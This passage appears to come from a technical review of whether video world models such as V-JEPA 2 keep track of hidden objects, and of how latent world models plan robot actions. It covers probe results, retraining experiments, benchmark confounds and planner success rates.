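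They then hid a random 90% of the remaining tokens, except those along the ball's approach. ViT-H now kept the ball for 1.1 seconds: the ball read as present in 87–95% of scenes from the second tubelet to the fifth. Over the same period, that share was near zero in the control without a ball. ViT-L and ViT-g still lost the ball within 0.3 seconds.

With so few visible patches from the same moment, ViT-H apparently relies more on the ball's earlier path. This may help explain why it scores 84.2% on IntPhys even though it loses the ball so quickly in the strip test. The IntPhys surprise test hides all the later frames, so the predictor has no neighbouring patches from the same moment to copy. ViT-H is also the only one of the three models to do well on IntPhys, though with three models this could be a coincidence.

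### A ball in a closed box

The encoder and predictor differ most clearly when a box closes over the ball. A linear probe on the encoder's tokens for the closed box detects whether a ball is inside with 91–100% accuracy throughout the 3.5 seconds after the box closes. For comparison, a probe detects a visible ball with 100% accuracy, even if the ball's radius is only four pixels.

The encoder processes the whole clip at once rather than updating a memory of the box from frame to frame, so the tokens for the closed box can take in information from earlier frames that show the ball. The predictor works from the encoder's output for the same clip but makes little use of this information.

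To test the predictor, Xie and Alanwar hid the inside of the box from the moment it opened. When the box had moved, the prediction was closer to a box with a ball in 5% of scenes after 0.53 seconds, 2% after 1.07 seconds and none after that. The share was also low, at 3–17%, when the box stayed in place.

The comparison may have been unfair because the encoder was tested with a trained probe and the predictor with a simple distance. The researchers therefore trained a probe to detect the ball in the encoder's vectors and applied it unchanged to the predictor's output. The probe found the ball in 2% of scenes after 0.53 seconds and in none at later times.

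A new probe trained on the predictor's own output distinguished clips in which a ball had entered the box from the controls with 99–100% accuracy. The output therefore contains some information about what happened earlier, but not in the same form as the encoder's representation of a ball at that place. A planner that compares predicted vectors with the encoder's vectors for a goal could easily miss this information.

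When a real hand hides an object, the encoder itself loses some of the information about it. Xie and Alanwar added a coin to footage of open palms that then closed. A probe on the hand's tokens detected the coin with 75–89% accuracy while the palm was open, but with only 56–59% accuracy after it closed. The near-perfect result for rendered boxes may therefore not carry over to ordinary video.

### Retraining the predictor

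A little training can change what the predictor predicts inside the box. Xie and Alanwar left the encoder frozen and trained ViT-H's predictor for 3,000 steps on rendered scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. Most training batches required it to predict the inside of the opened box. After training, the prediction was closer to a box with a ball in 100% of test scenes at every delay up to 2.93 seconds. In the controls without a ball in the box, the share stayed at 0–2%.

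The test scenes came from the same renderer as the training scenes, so the perfect score is not surprising. When the background came from natural video, the share was 85–97%. But the retrained predictor also kept predicting a moving ball when it should not have. Even when the end of a clip showed an empty strip, 65–100% of the earlier predictions were still closer to the present world until 1.6 seconds after the ball disappeared. The training seems to have taught the predictor to keep the ball in its predictions, but not to remove it when the clip shows that the ball is gone.

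The researchers trained ViT-L's encoder and predictor on natural video for another 16,000 steps and hid the same block in every frame, as in V-JEPA's original training. The predictor then kept a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, but it still lost stationary balls in most scenes. When some masks in training covered only part of the clip and a tenth of the batches showed rendered boxes, the predictor kept stationary balls and balls in boxes, but it tended to leave a moving ball where it was last visible.

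These results show that a model trained to predict representations can keep track of hidden objects. They don't show why the released models fail, because the new training differed from the original in clip length, the amount hidden and the choice of videos, among other things, and nobody has tested these factors separately.

In the experiment with real hands, the predictor learned the shortcut that a hand that once held a coin will show one when it opens. It was trained on clips in which the coin was either in the hand or never shown, and it also predicted a coin when someone had removed the coin before the hand closed.

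Adding clips with the coin removed to the training data, and training the encoder as well, corrected this. The final version predicted a coin in 75–100% of held-out clips where the hand held one, and in none of the others. However, the main held-out set had only eight events, and the set with two new people had four. The model did much worse on hands from magic-trick videos, predicting a coin in 56% of the clips with a coin and in about 40% of those where it had been removed.

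### Why a higher IntPhys score is not evidence of permanence

The box training raised ViT-H's IntPhys score from 84.2% to 93.3%. To test whether the model improved because it had learned that hidden objects persist, Xie and Alanwar trained predictors on other versions of the same scenes. The table compares their IntPhys scores with the share of scenes in which each predictor kept a hidden ball.

| Extra training for ViT-H's predictor | IntPhys | Moving ball after 1.07 s | Ball in a closed box |
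|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 3% | 0–17% |
| Predicting the inside of opened boxes | 93.3% | – | 100% |
| Same scenes, without masks aimed at the boxes | 94.3% | 88% | 0–30% |
| Nothing moves | 93.8% | 18% | 0–30% |
| Everything jumps to a random position in each frame | 88.7% | 58% | 0–30% |

Training without the box masks raised the IntPhys score just as much, even though the predictor still lost the ball in a box. The predictor trained on motionless scenes had the same IntPhys score but usually lost a moving ball. The predictors' ranking also changes with the scoring rule. The IntPhys scores alone therefore do not show which predictors kept a ball in a box.

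The scores can also move in opposite directions. The ViT-L model trained with several kinds of masks kept stationary and boxed balls in 100% of scenes after one second, but its IntPhys score with two context frames fell from 61.4% to 53.1%. The model trained on real hands scored 27–31% on IntPhys, well below chance.

A model can improve on a benchmark without learning object permanence, for example by becoming familiar with rendered scenes or by getting better at predicting visible changes. To attribute a gain to permanence, researchers need a control that provides the same training without persistent objects, and a separate test of what the predictor does with a hidden object.

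### What the hidden-strip test leaves open

The training on randomly jumping objects also exposes a weakness in the strip test. Such training can't teach a predictor that objects persist, but with it, the predictor still kept a hidden moving ball after 0.53 seconds in 95% of test scenes, up from 18%.

The predictor may have become familiar with the renderer, or it may have learned to copy nearby content. Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that their test can't separate these effects from learned persistence. Given this result, the released models may also lose the ball partly because the scenes look unfamiliar. Testing the retrained models with a different renderer, and the released ones on real video of objects passing behind things, would help distinguish these explanations.

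The scenes are also very uniform, with one path, one speed and rigid boxes. In the main test, the ball is visible for only about half a second before it disappears. Each percentage comes from 60 scenes and has a margin of error of up to 13 points, so the durations are accurate only to about one tubelet. The researchers did not test a model with a built-in object memory, which could have shown how high a good score on this test would be. They also did not measure whether retraining made the models worse at other tasks, such as recognising actions.

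The results apply to the released V-JEPA 2 predictors. The study did not cover V-JEPA 2.1, or the action-conditioned predictor used for planning, or the first-generation V-JEPA that scored 98% on IntPhys.

Giving the predictor better access to earlier information might narrow the gap between it and the encoder. *HERA* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds a small memory to the frozen predictor of a large V-JEPA 2 model. The memory stores selected tokens from the beginning, middle and end of the context and feeds them into the predictor at two points. After training on simulated videos, the model's accuracy on IntPhys 2 rose from 52.57% to 54.35%.

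That is a gain of nine pairs out of 506, which is too small to show that the memory solves the problem. Some subgroups improved much more. For example, the score rose from 46% to 63% on fixed-camera videos of objects that should keep their shape and surface. But that subgroup has only 52 pairs, and each subgroup score uses the context length that worked best for that subgroup.

### VideoMAE and Cosmos

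Predicting pixels does not solve the problem either. Xie and Alanwar gave VideoMAE the same strip to fill in and compared the pixels it produced with those of the two worlds. The large version kept the biggest ball for about 0.3 seconds and lost the smaller ones sooner or never reconstructed them. Two smaller models kept almost nothing. The test used checkered balls because, with plain ones, the scoring was biased towards "present" even when the model had never been shown a ball.

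Cosmos, the video generator that predicts coded frames one after another, needs a different readout. The researchers closed a box over a ball and measured how much more probable Cosmos made the codes for a ball at the reveal than the codes for no ball. They then subtracted the same quantity for a control:

memory = [log p(ball) − log p(no ball)] with the ball in the box − [log p(ball) − log p(no ball)] in the control

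The control in the table is the ball that left the frame. Values are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. Positive values indicate memory of the ball in the box. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Box | After 1.07 s | After 2.13 s |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in place | +20.7 (14.5 to 27.0) | +18.7 (13.3 to 24.2) |
| Moves | −2.7 (−9.0 to 3.0) | −10.3 (−17.4 to −3.6) |

When a ball is hidden in a box that stays still, Cosmos keeps the ball in its predictions, but V-JEPA 2 mostly does not. Neither model does so when the box moves and carries the ball along. If an empty box had been the only control, Cosmos would have seemed to pass the moving test too, with +20.1 nats after 1.07 seconds. The comparison with a ball that left the frame shows that Cosmos only predicted a ball somewhere in the scene. The researchers can't explain why the later value for the moving box is negative. They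 also ran Cosmos below its usual resolution and on only 30 scenes per condition, so these results may understate its abilities.

Tracking objects inside moving containers is also hard for language models that accept video. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) reports that such models scored near chance in earlier tests with a ball under identical cups. The paper's model carries an internal state from frame to frame, so it can update its estimate of the ball's location with each swap.

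### Events that continue out of view

An object can also change while out of view. Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether video generators account for this. Since generators produce pictures, a person or another model can judge the outcome directly.

Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, asked video generators to start a process such as pouring water, hide it for a while and then show it again. Their 225 tasks hide the process behind an object, in darkness or by turning the camera away. Among videos that followed these instructions, the process had advanced while hidden in 17% of those from Google's Veo 3 and 13% of those from OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro. When the process stayed in view, it advanced in 85% of videos, averaged across the two models.

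In one example, an air mattress with an open valve stopped deflating when the lights went out. The generator could show a mattress deflating in full view, so it had evidently learned what deflation looks like but did not continue it in the dark. This resembles the gap between V-JEPA 2's encoder and predictor, and it fits the probe results in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, where generators' internal activations separated possible from impossible videos. But hiding the process also complicates the instructions, which could account for some of the failures.

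Generators with a controllable camera did even worse, with progress in at most 3.4% of cases. Ma and colleagues examined one generator with a memory module, but only through examples. It reproduced the original scene accurately but left it unchanged when it should have changed in the meantime.

*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, covering 9,600 videos from 23 generators. In a typical task, a cat starts to jump onto a bed, the camera turns away, and the cat should be on the bed when the camera returns. Generators often resumed the scene from the point where the camera turned away. They had particular difficulty with objects that change in place, such as by folding or tipping over.

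Only 2,073 of the 9,600 videos could be scored for what happened out of view, because in many the object stayed in view or didn't return in a recognisable form. This also weakens the finding that a larger version of the Wan generator scored lower than a smaller one (0.62 against 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1). The two scores come from different subsets of videos, 18% of the larger model's output and 14% of the smaller one's. Two other benchmarks, *MBench* (2026) and *MemoBench*, also report that current generators struggle to update things that change out of view.

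*World Observer* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways in which generators fail when the camera turns away from an object. The object may stay in the frame when it should leave, disappear for good, return unchanged, or return in a plausible but wrong state. Their system avoids the problem by also generating a panoramic video, in which the object remains visible.

Training on suitable scenes seems to help video generators too. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 150 programs that render scenes about permanence and solidity, including boxes that swap places, and trained a 16-billion-parameter video model on those scenes. In blind comparisons, people ranked it first among the four models that continue a given video, and third among all 14 models tested. But the test scenes came from the same 150 programs as the training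 scenes so, as with V-JEPA 2's retrained predictor, it is unclear whether the model learned a general rule or patterns specific to one set of scenes.

Even a memory designed for hidden objects can be limited to certain kinds of motion. McMillen and Yilmaz (2026), in *Grid or Nodes?*, tested FloWM, a model that stores its surroundings on a grid and shifts the contents at five built-in velocities while they are out of view. A probe that read each grid cell separately found 66% of the hidden blocks, while a larger probe that read the whole grid found 89%. When blocks moved diagonally or faster than the built-in velocities allow, probes found at most 13% of them, even after further training on such motion.

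## From watching to planning: what the tests leave unknown

To plan, a model has to predict what each possible action would lead to. V-JEPA 2's original predictor has no input for actions, so Assran and colleagues plan with an action-conditioned predictor, in a model they call V-JEPA 2-AC. Xie and Alanwar's hidden-ball results come from the original predictor and may not apply to the action-conditioned one.

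### How V-JEPA 2-AC chooses an action

The new predictor is a transformer with about 300 million parameters. It learned from DROID, a collection of recordings of people remotely operating a robot arm. Each training clip lasts four seconds, at four frames per second. Seven numbers describe the gripper in each frame: three for its position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. An action is the change in these numbers from one frame to the next. The predictor learns to output the frozen encoder's features for the next frame, given the frames, gripper states and actions so far. A second loss term trains it to continue from its own predictions, which makes errors build up more slowly.

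To set a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The encoder turns this picture into features z_g and the current camera image into features z_k. The planner then searches for the actions that minimise a distance called the energy:

E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖ P(a₁, …, a_T; s_k, z_k) − z_g ‖₁

P is the predicted representation after T actions, and s_k is the current state of the gripper. The energy uses the same L1 distance as the surprise score, but it compares a prediction with what a person wants to happen instead of with what happened.

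The search, known as the cross-entropy method, works as follows:

1. Draw 800 candidate actions at random from bell curves centred on no movement.
2. Predict the outcome of each candidate and compute its energy.
3. Keep the candidates with the lowest energy, and shift and narrow the bell curves to fit them.
4. Repeat this ten times and take the centre of the final curves as the plan.
5. Carry out the first action, take a new picture and start again.

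One planning search takes 16 seconds. In the robot tests for which Assran and colleagues list the planning settings, the planner looked only one action ahead (T = 1), and a single action could move the gripper by at most about 13 cm. The planner therefore chose the small movement that the model predicted would make the scene look most like the goal picture.

### Results on two robot arms

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID. They compared it with Octo, which maps images directly to actions and which they had also trained on DROID. The table gives average success rates.

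| Task | What it involves | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | No object | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | Contact | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | Contact | 25% | 0% |
| Move a held cup | Continuous contact | 75% | 15% |
| Move a held box | Continuous contact | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | Contact, two subgoal pictures | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | Contact, two subgoal pictures | 65% | 10% |

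Each figure comes from 20 trials, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points. Placing a box requires grasping it first, yet the robot placed the box in 65% of trials and grasped it in only 25%. Even with so few trials, chance probably doesn't explain this gap, so the two tasks must differ in something else, such as the goal pictures or how the researchers counted successes.

For pick-and-place, a person also decides the order of events. The planner works for four steps toward a picture of the object in the gripper, ten toward a picture of it near its destination, and four toward the final picture. Without these subgoals, it would have to plan much further ahead. Assran and colleagues point out that over longer plans, prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

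None of the tasks is designed to hide an object, although the gripper may cover part of one. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* that occlusions are also rare in DROID. V-JEPA 2-AC therefore had little opportunity to learn about hidden objects from robot video, and its success rates provide almost no evidence of whether it did.

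A success rate is also hard to interpret without a baseline. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) compares V-JEPA 2-AC with a robot that does nothing. On a set of simulated tasks, doing nothing scored 69, V-JEPA 2-AC scored 80 and replaying a known solution scored 90. V-JEPA 2-AC thus covered only about half of the gap between doing nothing and replaying a known solution. Further training on recordings from the simulator raised its score to 84.

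### One frame at a time

In the probe and surprise tests, the encoder processes several frames together. For planning, Assran and colleagues encode every frame separately.

This makes the probe results on IntPhys largely irrelevant to the planner, because no single frame of an IntPhys video reveals a violation.

The same problem affects hidden objects. If the encoder receives only a picture of a closed box, its features are the same whether or not a ball is inside. The action-conditioned predictor has access to earlier frames during training, so it could in principle fill this gap, but the published energy formula starts from only the current frame and gripper state. If two scenes look identical now, the planner assigns any given action the same energy in both, whatever happened before. A planner that follows this formula can't use a memory of a hidden object, even if a probe finds one in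 the encoder.

Information that reaches the predictor may still not affect which action the planner chooses. The energy, which measures the predicted distance to the goal, is a sum over all features, and the planner uses it only to rank candidate actions. Suppose the features that describe a mug at the edge of the table add 12 to the energy of every candidate. Removing those features would lower every energy by 12 without changing the ranking. The mug affects the choice only if its features add more to the energy of some actions than others.

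### Probe scores and planning success

Smaller models tested in simulators make it easier to compare what a model represents with how well it plans, because the simulator records the true position of every object. DINO-WM (2024) adds a predictor to the frozen image encoder DINOv2. Terver and colleagues improved on this design, and later studies call their version JEPA-WM. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small encoder and predictor together and compresses each frame into a single vector of 192 numbers. All three models plan by searching for actions whose predicted features are close to those of a goal image.

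A common test is Push-T, in which a round pusher must move a T-shaped block to a target position and angle. Maes and colleagues trained linear probes to read the block's position and angle from each model's features. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) reports how often the models succeed at Push-T. The table also includes PLDM, an older model that learns its encoder and predictor together.

| Model | Probe correlation, block position | Probe correlation, block angle | Planning success on Push-T |
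|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 0.997 | 0.979 | 75% |
| LeWorldModel | 0.986 | 0.902 | 92% |
| PLDM | 0.938 | 0.745 | 74% |

DINO-WM has the best probe scores but plans no better than PLDM, which has the worst. LeWorldModel plans best, although its probe scores fall between the other two. The differences in scores shrink when small neural networks replace the linear probes, so all three models may contain enough information about the block for the task.

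*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) shows the same mismatch in a later model. It trains one model both to predict the next representation and to propose actions like those in its training recordings. The planner starts from these proposals instead of random movements and uses the predictor to improve them. LeWAM's success rate was 89.7% on tasks with a lot of contact, compared with 28.6% for LeWorldModel, and 46.2% compared with 10.9% on four tasks with the goal 100 steps away. Yet on Push-T, a linear probe explains 90% of the variation in the block's state from LeWAM's features, compared with 95% from LeWorldModel's.

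In a more direct test, Fu and colleagues removed the loss term that spreads LeWAM's representations out evenly. The share of variation explained by the probe fell from 90% to 88%, but planning success on Push-T fell by 25.3 percentage points. They argue that the term makes the distance to the goal more sensitive to changes in the block's state. A probe can pick out the features that describe the block and ignore the rest, but the planner has to use a distance computed over all of them.

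The gains from LeWAM also don't show that it predicts physics better, because its proposals come from learned behaviour. In tests on a real robot, the researchers used the proposals directly, without searching through predicted outcomes. The robot completed 30 of 90 trials, and 32 with a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder. A robot can therefore complete some contact tasks without using predictions to choose its actions.

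The comparison between V-JEPA and DINO encoders supports the same conclusion. Attentive probes on V-JEPA 2 ViT-L recognise actions in Something-Something v2 with 73.7% accuracy, compared with 50.7% for probes on a larger DINOv2. But when Terver and colleagues trained action-conditioned predictors on several frozen encoders of the same size, the DINO encoders clearly led to better planning. They suggest that DINO separates objects more sharply, so that a moving object changes only a few tokens. They also gave V-JEPA each frame separately, as a two-frame video of identical images, which removes the motion it is good at representing. Their comparison did not include V-JEPA 2.1, whose training was meant to make each token describe its own location better.

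Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, studied a different kind of robot model, which generates video of what would follow an action. They compared six encoders and found that how realistic the video looked was not enough to identify the best model for control. They favour encoders trained to represent the content of images over those trained to reproduce pixels. The results support planning with learned representations in general, but provide little evidence about V-JEPA's particular training objective.

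Planning can still fail when a model's features lack necessary information. When Fu and colleagues removed the term that prevents collapse from LeWorldModel, probes could no longer recover anything about the block, and a planner can't work with such features. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes a less extreme case, in which the encoder doesn't collapse but omits physical variables that the task requires. Training it to include them improved both prediction and planning. Once a model represents the basics, though, a slightly higher probe score doesn't reliably indicate a better planner.

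### Surprise, wrong actions and colour

Maes and colleagues also measured LeWorldModel's surprise in three simulated environments. Teleporting objects to random positions raised surprise significantly in all three, while suddenly changing an object's colour had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. They conclude that the model is more sensitive to physical changes than to visual ones, but this comparison needs a direct test of the difference, because a significant effect and a non-significant one can be similar in size.

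The surprise test doesn't predict planning success either. It gave the same positive result in all three environments, but LeWorldModel's success rate in them ranges from 66% to 92%, according to *Two Actions from One State*.

Hristov and colleagues tested whether such models use the action they receive. They kept the observed outcome fixed and compared the prediction error for the correct action with the error for a reversed one. Reversing the action raised the error in LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, so all three predictors depend on the action. On Push-T, with actions at three-quarters strength, reversal multiplied LeWorldModel's error by about 30 but raised DINO-WM's by only 1.4% and JEPA-WM's by 0.8%. The DINO-based models average their error over every image patch, and a small pusher affects few patches. A small difference can still be enough for planning, because the planner compares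 candidates that share the same background.

Hristov and colleagues also shifted the hue of a motionless scene by an amount that changed the pixels about as much as the action did. This raised the error more than reversing the action did in all three models, by a factor of 16 in DINO-WM and 6 in JEPA-WM. Turning the grey block blue, the colour of the pusher, raised LeWorldModel's error more than turning it orange in 233 of 256 episodes. The choice of colours may therefore help explain why Maes and colleagues found only a weak effect of colour.

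Sensitivity to colour may be reasonable on Push-T, where colour distinguishes the pusher from the block and a sudden change could count as one object turning into another. But with this sensitivity, a high error can't be attributed to physics alone, just as with V-JEPA 2 on passive video.

A model's surprise can become more sensitive to altered clips without its forecasts improving. In *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (Khan, 2026), a LeWorldModel trained on video from farm robots learned to match its features for colour images to its features for depth images. The gap in surprise between altered and ordinary clips grew from 0.067 to 0.120. On the same kind of farm video, however, the similarity between the model's ten-step forecasts and the actual outcome fell slightly, from 0.903 to 0.890. Both measures improved on unfamiliar scenes, but Khan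 did not test planning.

### Success with an unreliable score

A planner can succeed even if its model often ranks the wrong action first. Zhang and Li (2026) showed this in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* by running the action sequences that DINO-WM and JEPA-WM considered in a simulator, each from the same starting point. They compared a small search of 320 sequences with the standard search of 9,000. The table gives success rates for JEPA-WM over 144 episodes per task. PointMaze requires moving a ball through a maze, and Wall requires reaching another room through a door.

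| Task | Search | With replanning | One plan, no replanning | Best-ranked final candidate | Random final candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | Small | 89.6% | 61.8% | 56.2% | 34.0% |
| PointMaze | Standard | 91.0% | 77.1% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Push-T | Small | 36.1% | 12.5% | 18.1% | 1.8% |
| Push-T | Standard | 68.1% | 67.4% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Wall | Small | 54.9% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 3.9% |
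| Wall | Standard | 87.5% | 73.6% | 74.3% | 71.7% |

With the small search on PointMaze, the final candidates included a successful sequence in 90.3% of episodes, but the model ranked a successful one first in only 56.2%. Replanning made up for most of these mistakes. After the standard search, the best-ranked candidate did no better than a random one.

The model's score is still useful. On Push-T, the success rate of a random final candidate rose from 1.8% to 66.7% with the standard search, which used the score to select candidates over 30 rounds. By the end, this had removed most of the bad candidates. Zhang and Li conclude only that a success rate alone doesn't measure how accurately the model ranks actions, and their evidence supports this well.

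They also separated prediction errors from errors in the distance measure by computing the distance to the goal from the actual outcome instead of the predicted one. On PointMaze, this removed about 90% of the ranking error, so most of the error came from the predictor. On Push-T, it removed less than 10%, so even with perfect predictions, the planner would have a poor measure of which outcome is closer to the goal.

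Replanning can compensate for a biased model. In one reaching task, V-JEPA 2-AC's energy was lowest for a movement in the right direction but only about half the required length. If the planner used a new camera image before each movement and made the same proportional error each time, three movements would cover seven-eighths of the distance.

Such corrections work only if the robot can undo its mistakes. When it can't, replanning is a poor substitute for representing the relevant physical facts, such as whether a cup has tipped over. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) tested models on one task with a cup that can tip over and another with a cliff. With the goal forty steps away, planning failed in 38–52% of trials with the cup and 41–76% with the cliff, mostly because of events the robot could not reverse. In the models' representations, tipped cups were mixed in with upright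 ones, so the distance to the goal was a poor guide to whether the cup was still standing.

Planner settings can also hide what a model can do. A planner may score the outcome it predicts ten steps ahead but carry out only the first few steps. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang fixed LeWorldModel's planning on Push-T and on TwoRoom, a task similar to Wall, by scoring the predicted state at the end of those first few steps instead.

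*VIScore*, a diagnostic that covers the encoder, the predictor, the planner and the amount of error a task tolerates, has a correlation of 0.90 with planning success rates. It includes parts of the system that probes and surprise tests leave out, which helps explain why it predicts success well.

### Walls as a test of solidity

JEPA-WM has a 73.6% success rate without replanning on Wall, a task in which an agent must move between rooms through a door. This is evidence that the model's predictions account for the wall, because otherwise its plans would tend to send the agent straight towards the goal and into the wall. But the wall and door never move, so the model could have learned where motion stops in this one layout without learning that solid things block each other.

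*Two Actions from One State* measures how accurately the predicted effect of an action can be read from a model's representations in TwoRoom. A readout that received only the action had a median relative error of 0.011 in open space and 0.48 at walls, where the same action has a different effect. The paper's model, Fork-JEPA, learns from pairs of futures that start from the same state and follow different actions. Its error at walls was 0.14, so its predictions contain information about the wall that the action alone doesn't provide.

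LeWorldModel's error at walls was 0.99, about what a model would get by predicting that the action has no effect. It still succeeded in 86% of episodes, compared with 100% for Fork-JEPA. The planner may be able to succeed without representing the wall. However, the readout also failed in open space and on representations of the actual outcomes, so it may just be bad at extracting small movements from LeWorldModel's features.

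### Hidden objects in planning tasks

The experiments that come closest to testing object permanence in an action-conditioned predictor measure related abilities. *PhiJEPA* (2026) evaluates planning on Push-T with magenta squares covering parts of the starting image and the goal image left clear. This tests whether a model can cope with missing parts of an image, but doesn't require it to remember an object that was visible earlier and then disappeared.

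Another benchmark, Occluded Push, comes closer. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a task in which a robot has to push an object into a goal region, but the object may be hidden behind a screen. The same camera image can precede a push that hits the object and one that misses it, so the robot needs information that isn't in the image. The success rate would still depend on the quality of the search and the chance to try again, as well as on the predictor's memory.

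*EpicWorldModel* (2026) deals with hidden parts of a scene by predicting a range of possible futures, which could help a planner when an object's position is uncertain. V-JEPA 2-AC makes a single prediction, which may leave out an unlikely position for an object even when the plan should account for it.

### What an observer can learn from a plan

An observer can record every candidate action that V-JEPA 2-AC evaluates, along with its energy, although the model can't explain its choice in words. The energy is a sum over a 16-by-16 grid of patches, so the observer can also calculate which parts of the image made one action score better than another. Replacing the goal picture or editing one object in the scene would then show whether the choice depends on what was changed.

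Even this record lacks the model's prediction for the action the planner takes. The planner carries out the average of the best candidates but, as Zhang and Li point out, never scores that average. An observer has to run the predictor again to get the prediction.

The prediction is a set of feature vectors, which researchers can turn into pictures with a separately trained decoder. Terver and colleagues did this for a robot arm beside a cup, using one sequence of actions that closes the gripper before lifting and another that leaves it open. The cup should rise only in the first case. They judged that JEPA-WM predicted the difference better than V-JEPA 2-AC. This directly tests a physical consequence of an action, but it is a single scene judged by eye, and the decoder can lose or add detail. For example, pictures decoded from LeWorldModel's predictions do not fully preserve the angle of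 the gripper.

A low energy means only that the predicted features are close to those of the goal picture. It isn't an estimate of how likely the plan is to work. When the planning horizon is one action, an observer also can't infer from the plan what the robot will do after that action.

Reaching for a hidden object would be especially easy to misread. Suppose someone puts a mug behind a box, and V-JEPA 2-AC moves the gripper behind the box. If the goal picture shows the gripper there, the planner would make the same movement even if there were no mug, so the movement wouldn't show that the model remembers the mug.
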